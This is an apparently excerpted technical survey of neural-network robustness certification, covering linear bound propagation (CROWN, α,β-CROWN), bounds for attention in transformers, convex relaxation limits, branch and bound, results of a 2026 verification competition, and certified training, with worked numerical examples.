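A certifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. For the smallest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues tested, storing one coefficient for each pair of hidden neuron and input takes about 25 million numbers per image, or 100 megabytes in single precision. A batch of 250 images would need more than the 24 gigabytes on the graphics card that most entrants in the 2026 verification competition used. A certifier can use smaller batches, but if the network is large enough, even one image needs too much memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with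 Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes two techniques that AI developers use to divide large models among several processors and applies them to certification.

### CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang and colleagues describe the backward pass of their method, CROWN, without mentioning duality. CROWN encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines, valid for inputs between l and u. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and CROWN replaces each output with one of its two lines. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the output's weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain.

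In the two-input network, both outputs have weight −1, so CROWN uses the upper lines:

c − h₁ − h₂ ≥ c − (a₁/2 + 1) − (a₂/2 + 1) = c − 2 − x₁ ≥ c − 3.

The coefficients computed during backward substitution are the dual network's ν values with the opposite sign. DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) uses the same substitution but derives it from abstract interpretation. For each neuron, it stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound and two numbers that bound the neuron's range.

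The main difference from Wong and Kolter's pass is the choice of α, the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, gives both lines the same slope, as Wong and Kolter's pass does. CROWN lets the slopes differ. A common rule, which DeepPoly uses, sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the area is 6 for α = 0 and 2 for α = 1, while parallel lines leave an area of 3. With l = −3 and u = 1, α = 0 leaves the smaller area. Zhang and colleagues report that choosing the lines separately for each neuron increased certified radii by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

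A small area does not always give a good bound. Change the example's margin to c + h₁ + h₂, whose true minimum is c. Since an attacker now wants the outputs to be small, the lower lines matter, and using the same α for both gives

c + αa₁ + αa₂ = c + 2αx₁ ≥ c − 2α.

The bound is exact at α = 0 and loosens to c − 1 at Wong and Kolter's slope of ½ and to c − 2 at α = 1. All three slopes leave the same area of 4 between the lines, so the area rule gives no basis for choosing α = 0.

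### Improving the slopes by gradient ascent

The best α can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. With a single input x between −1 and 1, for example, the margin c + max(x, 0) − x/2 has its minimum, c, at x = 0. The −x/2 term comes from a second ReLU that is always active. Replacing max(x, 0) by αx gives a lower bound of c − |α − ½|, which is exact at α = ½ and too low by ½ at α = 0 and α = 1.

α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes the bound, works out how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearest end. In the example, a search that starts at α = 0 with steps of 0.1 reaches the exact answer after five steps. Every bound along the way is valid, so the program can stop as soon as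 one is positive.

With fixed l and u for the hidden neurons, this search can at best match the linear program. But l and u also come from backward passes, whose slopes can be optimised too. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises the hidden bounds and the final bound together. Tighter values of l and u make the triangles smaller, so the final bound can be tighter than that of a linear program built from the original values. However, every step repeats much of the computation, and the best slope for one neuron's bound may be a poor slope for another's.

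The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how well these bounds work on their own. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, first attacks the network with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if these fail. It finished ninth out of thirteen, ahead of several programs that also use exact methods or split the problem into cases. The ranking depends partly on which benchmarks each program could read, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the bounds on a given network.

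Optimising the slopes works less well for some regions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares bounds over ℓ2 balls. At small radii, α-CROWN's bounds are close to those of the paper's own method, but they worsen much faster as the radius grows.

### Sigmoids and other smooth functions

Backward substitution works for any function that a program can enclose between two lines, such as the sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The sigmoid curves upwards for negative y and downwards for positive y. If l and u are both positive, the curve between them lies below its tangents and above the straight line joining its endpoints, so CROWN uses a tangent as the upper line and the joining line as the lower one. If both are negative, CROWN swaps the two.

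When l is negative and u is positive, neither rule covers the whole range. For the upper line, CROWN uses the line through the curve's left endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the positive side. If the tangent point would lie beyond u, CROWN uses the line between the endpoints instead. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line starts at (−2, 0.119), touches the curve near y = 0.92 and has a slope of 0.204. By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope, and the two lines are about 0.05 apart, whereas the triangle for a ReLU with the same l and u is 1 unit high at y = 0.

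Zhang and colleagues give similar rules for the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent. All of these functions take a single number, so two lines in the plane are enough to bound each one. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also multiply uncertain numbers together.

### Products and softmax in attention

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. In an attention layer, linear functions turn each token's numbers into three lists, the query, key and value. The score that token i gives to token j is

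aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The layer's output for token i is the average of all the values vⱼ with these weights. As *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes, attention therefore involves two matrix multiplications and a softmax, and when the inputs are uncertain, both factors in each multiplication are uncertain.

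Linear bounds on a product come from multiplying quantities of known sign. Suppose q and k each lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Then (q − 0.5)(k − 0.5) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

qk ≥ 0.5q + 0.5k − 0.25.

Likewise, (q − 0.5)(1.5 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75, and swapping q and k gives a second upper bound. The right-hand sides are linear, so the backward pass can continue through them.

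Now suppose both numbers depend on the same input t, with q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t for t between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the range 0.25 to 2.25. The linear lower bound is 0.75, because q + k is always 2. Each linear upper bound alone gives 1.75, but averaging the two gives qk ≤ q + k − 0.75 = 1.25. As with the slope of a ReLU, the best combination depends on the rest of the network. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products in attention.

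Errors in these bounds add up. Each attention score in the language model GPT-2 small is the sum of 64 such products, divided by 8. The softmax then exponentiates the score, so raising the score by 1 multiplies its exponential by about 2.7.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, remove one source of looseness by finding the smallest possible weighted average of fixed values vⱼ when each score can lie anywhere in a given interval. Raising a token's score moves the average towards that token's value, so the minimum gives tokens with values below the average their highest scores and the others their lowest. After sorting the values, the program only has to find where the low group ends. With 100 tokens, that leaves about 100 combinations to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰. They prove that no sound method can do better from the score intervals alone, so any further improvement must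 use the way the scores and values depend on one another. They tested the method on attention models for small images.

Language models also contain layer normalisation, which divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that exact solvers based on linear arithmetic cannot represent this division or the exponentials in softmax, and uses CROWN instead. On a small ReLU network, where an exact solver could check the result, CROWN found the true radius. No such check exists for the transformer, so the paper reports each certified radius next to the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The true radius lies between the two.

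### How large a transformer has been certified

The competition's ViT benchmark, which applies attention to CIFAR-10-sized images, uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Several groups have applied zonotopes to language models, including Duong, Le and Nguyen in *ZonoGPT* (2026). *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) checks fairness properties with them, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them through the program CORA.

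Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for all of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and say they know of no earlier verification of a whole model at that size. They use polynomial zonotopes, which may contain products of the shared coefficients. In the example with q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, a polynomial zonotope stores the product as 1 − t² and gives its exact range. The paper also adds the constraint that the attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the separate bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Without the constraint, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the first token might not receive the most attention. Since the lower bounds sum to 1, the constraint leaves only the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

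Passing these sets through many layers would create too many terms. Zhang and colleagues instead use the network's derivatives at the data point to approximate a whole stack of layers with one linear function. They keep the 64 or 128 input directions with the largest effects and put everything else, including the error of the linear approximation, into a remainder. The table gives the share of cases they report as certified and the share in which random sampling and projected gradient descent found no counterexample. BERT-tiny is a small language model that they tested on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

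| Model and property | ε | Reported as certified | No counterexample found | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, class of the review | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |
| GPT-2 small, most attended token in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, most attended token in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
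| GPT-2 medium, most attended token in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

The 90% figure for GPT-2 small covers only the 20 tokens that the model ranked highest on the unperturbed input. In 45 of 50 cases, none of the other 19 could overtake the first. When Zhang and colleagues included the other 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, the figure fell to 40% (20 of 50).

Even these figures are not strictly certificates, because a sound method needs a proven upper limit on the remainder. For results that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for the complete GPT-2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but this does not prove that none exists. They also derive a proven limit, but on a small four-layer transformer the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of it. Using the proven limit there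 would make the remainder at least 75 times as large and would probably certify far fewer inputs. Only the first-layer result in the table has a full mathematical proof, and it concerns where one layer directs its attention, not which token the model predicts.

Ordinary linear bounds do worse on this model. For the second-layer property, CROWN certified 0.2% of cases and IBP certified 26.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute CROWN's failure to errors that grow as it substitutes backwards through softmax. On a modified BERT-tiny, α-CROWN certified 80% of the reviews at ε = 0.002. That result does not depend on a sampled remainder, but BERT-tiny has only about 4 million parameters.

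The radius is also very small. Zhang and colleagues let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε. They estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour. The region therefore contains no other text that a user could type. A guarantee for it protects against small numerical disturbances inside the model, but not against a typing error, a synonym or a malicious instruction. The method can also handle regions that contain whole paraphrases, which they tried with sets of five sentences of equal length. Each certificate covers a whole set and concerns attention in BERT-tiny's first layer. The rate at which they could certify that the most attended token stays the same was at most 57%.

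No result here comes close to certifying a deployed language model. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Its users wrote prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas the second-layer tests on GPT-2 small used eight. A certificate for one next token does not cover the rest of an answer, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Computing time also rises steeply with model size. GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but bounding the attention in its second layer took about 120 times as long, or 45 minutes per input.

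## How loose the bounds are and how case splitting tightens them

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it could not certify the two-input network at c = 2.5, although the network's prediction is robust. In deeper networks, the error from the relaxation accumulates from layer to layer, and Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) warn in *PRIMA* that it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

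### The best possible single-neuron relaxation

The fast backward passes usually fall short of the triangle relaxation's exact minimum. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested by brute force whether solving the linear programs exactly would close the gap. They first proved that a large family of methods, including Wong and Kolter's pass, CROWN and zonotopes, shares a limit on how tight its bounds can be. For ReLU networks, this limit is given by the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable ReLU and takes l and u from linear programs of the same kind. Taking the dual of the unrelaxed problem leads to the same limit.

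They then computed the limit for each image by solving two linear programs per hidden neuron, layer by layer, and one more for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's pass, projected gradient descent, and the mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to certify.

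| Training | ε | Attack succeeded | Mixed-integer solver | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the network trained on attacks, the linear programs certified about 10% more of the images than the fast pass did. They still failed to certify at least 27% of the images, even though the mixed-integer solver had proved those images robust.

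Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded with the largest radius that the relaxations could certify, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacks, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which can miss closer counterexamples, but the mixed-integer results show that the relaxation causes much of it.

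No algorithm in this family can improve on these figures, but the gap to the exact solver depends heavily on the network. In the last row of the table, where the network was trained to optimize the bound itself, the best linear program certifies almost every image that the exact solver does.

### What convex relaxations can express

Since the looseness depends on the network, a designer might look for another network that computes the same function but has exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that networks can express every convex piecewise linear function of one input with exact bounds from the triangle relaxation or DeepPoly, but not from IBP. For example, |x| can be written as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each ReLU by 1 and their sum by 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs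 from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1.

The triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof of this by Baader and colleagues. The usual network computes h + x₂, where h = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle allows h to reach (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At (1, 1), the relaxed output can reach 1.5, although the true output is 1.

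The missing fact is that h + x₂ never exceeds 1, and a relaxation that constrains h and x₂ together can include it. Mao and colleagues show that such a relaxation gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, and that the groups of neurons it constrains together don't have to grow with the number of inputs.

Considering neurons jointly does not always work, even if the relaxation covers an entire layer as tightly as a convex set can. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer that computes

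u₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0), u₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value over the region is 1. The first layer outputs (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) at x = (−1, −1) and (0, 2) at x = (−1, 1). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1). No input produces this midpoint, but the final output there would be 0, so a certifier that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex set before moving to the next cannot prove a lower bound above 0. If the margin is the output minus 0.5, its true minimum is 0.5, but the best lower bound such a certifier can prove is −0.5.

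They prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. Its size alone is not very alarming, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 multiplies both the error and the true margin by 100. More importantly, the limit remains when the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly, and it also applies to sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks.

There are two ways around the limit. One is to add ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged but make the joint relaxation exact. Mao and colleagues prove that a polynomial number is enough, whereas no such change can make single-neuron relaxations exact in general. The other is to split the input region into convex pieces and bound each separately, which takes fewer pieces with joint relaxations than with single-neuron ones. Neither makes certification fast in the worst case, because computing the tightest convex set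 for a wide layer can take exponential time.

### Joint constraints and cutting planes

PRIMA relaxes small groups of neurons, typically three to five at a time. For each group, it first bounds the ReLU inputs and their sums and differences. In the two-input network, this gives eight constraints, which keep a₁, a₂, a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ between −2 and 2. PRIMA then cuts the resulting shape along a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0, so that both ReLUs are linear on each piece. Finally, it encloses the outputs of all the pieces in one convex set. The outputs of every piece satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the convex set does too, and the bound on the margin improves from c − 3 to the exact value, c − 2.

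The number of possible groups limits this approach. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA uses only some of them and limits how much they overlap. It also computes an approximate convex hull for each group, in polynomial instead of exponential time. A linear-program solver must then handle the extra constraints. Müller and colleagues report certifying up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% on sigmoid networks and 34% on hyperbolic tangent networks. They also bounded the output of a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

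A certifier can also add constraints only where it needs them. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real input satisfies but the current solution of the relaxation violates. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives cutting planes for one ReLU at a time. Unlike the triangle, which sees only the weighted sum a, these inequalities use the individual inputs to the neuron. In the two-input network, x₁ is at most 1, so

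h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) ≤ 1 + x₂, h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) ≤ 1 − x₂.

The false solution x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 violates both h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which is again exact, although each inequality involves only one ReLU. The triangle's upper edge for h₁ is the average of h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, so it is weaker than the two together.

These inequalities are outside the family that Salman and colleagues studied, and the 2020 paper's fast algorithm certified more than the best method in that family could. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of them, so the certifier searches for violated ones, adds them and solves again. The program α,β-CROWN does most of this work without a linear-program solver by including cutting planes in its backward pass.

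### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to link neurons is through products of their values. A ReLU with input a and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0, where the last condition holds because h is either 0 or a. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables must be at least zero when it is expanded and its products are replaced with the new variables.

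This requirement is enough to certify the two-input network at c = 2.5. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the equations h₁² = h₁a₁ and h₂² = h₂a₂ and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

The second square is at least zero, so s ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.42, and the margin is at least 0.08. The true minimum is 0.5, so this bound is still loose, but it is tighter than the −0.5 from the triangles.

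The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100 million entries. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, semidefinite methods are too slow above roughly this size. They also take too much computation for certifiers to use them to bound the hidden neurons, so these bounds must come from weaker methods.

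SDP-CROWN (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) brings some of this precision into the backward pass for ℓ2 balls. α-CROWN encloses each layer's ReLU inputs in a box, but the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN also encloses the inputs in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This works well unless the weights rotate a long, thin ellipsoid to an oblique angle, because any axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains it must be much wider than the original.

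Affine-Image Propagation keeps the tilted shape by describing it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights. It also chooses the slopes of the linear bounds freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Keeping the tilted shape would normally require a large semidefinite constraint. The method replaces this constraint with a scaled form of diagonal dominance, which compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition takes little compute to check on a graphics card. It is stricter than necessary, so the bounds remain valid but lose some precision.

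On five networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants, the new bounds certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method. Computing them took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN. The regions are small, however, with a largest CIFAR-10 radius of 32/255 (0.125) in Euclidean distance, whereas the corners of the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 are 1.74 from its center.

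### Branch and bound

A certifier can reduce the error of any of these relaxations by dividing the problem into cases. Branch and bound does this only where the bound is too low:

1. Start a list of open cases with the whole region as its only entry.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case is proved.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
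4. If there is none, choose an unstable ReLU and put two new cases on the list, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. Return to step 2.

In each new case, the chosen ReLU is stable and needs no triangle. The process must end, since a case with no unstable ReLUs can be solved exactly as a linear program. If the list becomes empty, the prediction is certified, because the proved cases together cover the whole region.

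For the two-input network with c = 2.5, the triangle relaxation gives the following bounds.

| Case | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ | Lower bound on margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | Split on a₁ |
| a₁ ≤ 0 | a₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| a₁ ≥ 0 | a₁ + a₂/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | Split on a₂ |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 | a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≤ 0 | a₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | Proved |

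When a₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second can't output more than 2, so the relaxation proves this case without further splitting. When a₁ ≥ 0, the bound doesn't improve until the program also splits on a₂. Bounding the three final cases proves that the margin is at least 0.5, its exact minimum. Listing the activation patterns takes four cases, so splitting avoids only one here, but in a larger network, proving a case early avoids checking all the patterns within it. In the worst case, n unstable ReLUs still lead to 2ⁿ cases.

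The program can also stop early, because the lowest bound among the proved and open cases is valid for the whole region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stops early when a quick bound is enough.

The choice of ReLU in step 4 doesn't affect whether the result is correct, but it can greatly affect the number of cases. One common rule is to quickly estimate how much each split would raise the bound and pick the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes the few ReLUs with the highest estimates, computes bounds for the cases each would create, and picks the one with the best bounds.

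A program can instead split the input region. Anderson and colleagues prove that the lowest of the bounds for the separate parts is valid for the whole region. For a network with one layer, this bound is never worse than the original linear program's and approaches the exact value as the parts shrink. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ in half raises the bound only from −0.5 to about −0.17. Cutting it into quarters gives a bound of 0.1, which certifies the prediction with four parts instead of three cases. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft networks. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

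### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Branch and bound may need thousands of bounds per image, so a fast backward pass is attractive. But the ordinary pass uses only part of the information a split provides. In the case a₁ ≤ 0, it sets h₁ = 0 but still minimises its final linear expression over the whole input box, including points where a₁ is positive.

Suppose that, in this case, a backward pass reaches the inputs with the expression 3 − 2x₁ − x₂ as a lower bound on some margin. Over the box, the expression is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals 0. But a₁ = x₁ + x₂ is 2 at that point, so the point lies outside the case. β-CROWN adds βa₁ to the expression, where β is any number that is at least zero. Within the case, a₁ is zero or negative, so the new expression is never higher than the old one and is still a valid lower bound. Its smallest value over the box is

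3 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|,

which is 0 for β = 0 and 2 for β = 1. Since 2 is the true minimum of the original expression over the case, nothing is lost.

In a deep network, the backward pass makes this change when it reaches the layer with the split ReLU. It adds β to the coefficient of the ReLU's input if the split restricts that input to negative values, and subtracts β if the split restricts it to positive values. Each split has its own β, a multiplier like those in the dual problem. Gradient ascent improves every β together with the slopes α, and the bound is valid at every step.

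The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. If one ReLU receives x and another receives x − 1, the case x ≤ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 is impossible. Using the same β for both splits adds βx − β(x − 1) = β to the bound. The program can increase β without limit, so the bound soon becomes positive and the program discards the case.

When the bounds l and u on hidden neurons are fixed, the best β-CROWN bound equals that of a linear program that includes the split constraints. Wang and colleagues also optimise l and u, which sometimes gives a tighter bound. Their method runs efficiently on graphics cards, and on a set of CIFAR-10 problems it was up to 1,000 times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. When stopped early, it certified more images than a leading semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time.

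Later experiments with ℓ2 balls directly compare bounds with and without splitting. The table shows the share of images certified in *Affine-Image Propagation*. The methods that split had a limit of 150 seconds per image. β-CROWN here adds splitting to α-CROWN's bounds.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Affine-image bounds | Affine-image bounds with splitting | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
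| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

Splitting helps in every row, but tighter bounds help more. On the first network, affine-image bounds alone certified more than twice as many images as β-CROWN and took an average of 10 seconds per image, compared with 109 for β-CROWN. Each further level of splitting can double the number of cases, so a program that starts with loose bounds often runs out of time.

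### The 2026 verification competition

The 2026 competition compared thirteen programs on many kinds of network. Each instance is a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In most benchmarks, the time limits add up to at most six hours. Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of similar cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card. The other two had fewer cores and a graphics card with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

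A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time or gave no answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best program on each benchmark scored 100. The regular track had 3,373 instances across the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for.

| Place | Program | Score | Instances decided | Reported as proved | Counterexamples |
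|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
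| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the instances. It combines β-CROWN with cutting planes and mixed-integer programming. Vibecheck came close behind with a similar mixture of methods, including branch and bound on a graphics card. Its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best programs combine linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics cards, as in the previous year.

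The 94% figure is weak evidence about large networks, because almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The scores correct for this by giving every benchmark equal weight, so Bright ranks below NNV although it decided more instances. The benchmarks are also not a random sample of real problems, since the participants voted on them.

SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but reported only 27% as many proofs. Most of the difference is therefore in proving robustness, where splitting and cutting planes should help. But SuperSimple may also have reported fewer proofs because it took part in only 17 benchmarks and ran without a graphics card, while α,β-CROWN took part in all 24 and used one. The ℓ2 experiments are better evidence on splitting because they used the same bounds with and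 without it.

Even the winner left 209 instances undecided, and in separate tests it ran out of time on 5% of tasks for image classifiers trained specifically for certification. Networks trained only on attacks are even harder to certify. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still cannot certify them in a reasonable time, despite progress in branch and bound.

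## Training predictors that can be certified

Even the best certification programs prove little about a network that was not trained to be certifiable. Certified training includes the certification bounds in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which they are tight. This usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### Why most networks get no certificate

Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. Under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1, the error rose to 81.68%, and their bound certified none of the images. Most of the images could not be certified because the attack had found a counterexample. For the other 18%, the attack found no counterexample, but the bound was too loose to show whether the network was robust. The largest radius Wong and Kolter could certify around a correctly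 classified image was typically about 0.007.

Training on attacks removes many of the counterexamples, but it does not tighten the bounds. De Palma trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but a branch-and-bound program given up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. For a network trained at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.62%, and the program certified none of the images.

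A variant of the two-input network shows how this can happen. Let

a₁ = x₁ + t·x₂, a₂ = x₁ − t·x₂,

margin = 2.5 − max(a₁, 0) − max(a₂, 0),

where t is a weight between 0 and 1 that training can change. Setting t = 1 gives the earlier network with c = 2.5. Over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), the smallest margin is 0.5 for every t, because x₂ cancels at the worst inputs. Attacks around this point therefore give training no reason to change t. IBP ignores the cancellation, so its lower bound is 0.5 − 2t. This is −1.5 at t = 1 and becomes positive only when t is below 0.25.

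### Minimising the loss over the outer approximation

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins m₁, m₂, … over the rival classes:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …).

The loss falls whenever a margin rises, so replacing every margin with its lower bound over the region gives an upper bound on the loss at any input in the region. Certified training minimises the sum of these upper bounds over the training examples. Software can differentiate the bounds, including those on hidden neurons, with respect to the weights, so the usual training algorithms still work.

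At t = 1, the example's IBP bound gives a loss of 1.70 at (0, 0), although the true worst loss is 0.47. Gradient descent on the bound reduces t, and at t = 0 the two losses are equal. The true smallest margin has not changed, but the network now computes a different function, for which the box is exact. If a second data point (3, 0) belongs to the other class, training on it also reduces t, because IBP's lower bound on the margin there is 1.5 − 2t, while the true smallest margin is 1.5.

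This change can reduce accuracy. Suppose that (0, 3) also belongs to the other class. The network classifies it correctly only if t is above 0.83, so no value of t does this and also lets IBP certify (0, 0). Adding one more ReLU resolves the conflict. If the margin also subtracts 3·max(x₂ − 1, 0), IBP certifies all three points at t = 0. The three regions do not overlap, so the accuracy loss came from requiring a network with only two ReLUs to be easy to bound.

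Wong and Kolter used their backward-pass bound in this kind of training in 2018. The table gives their error rates on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

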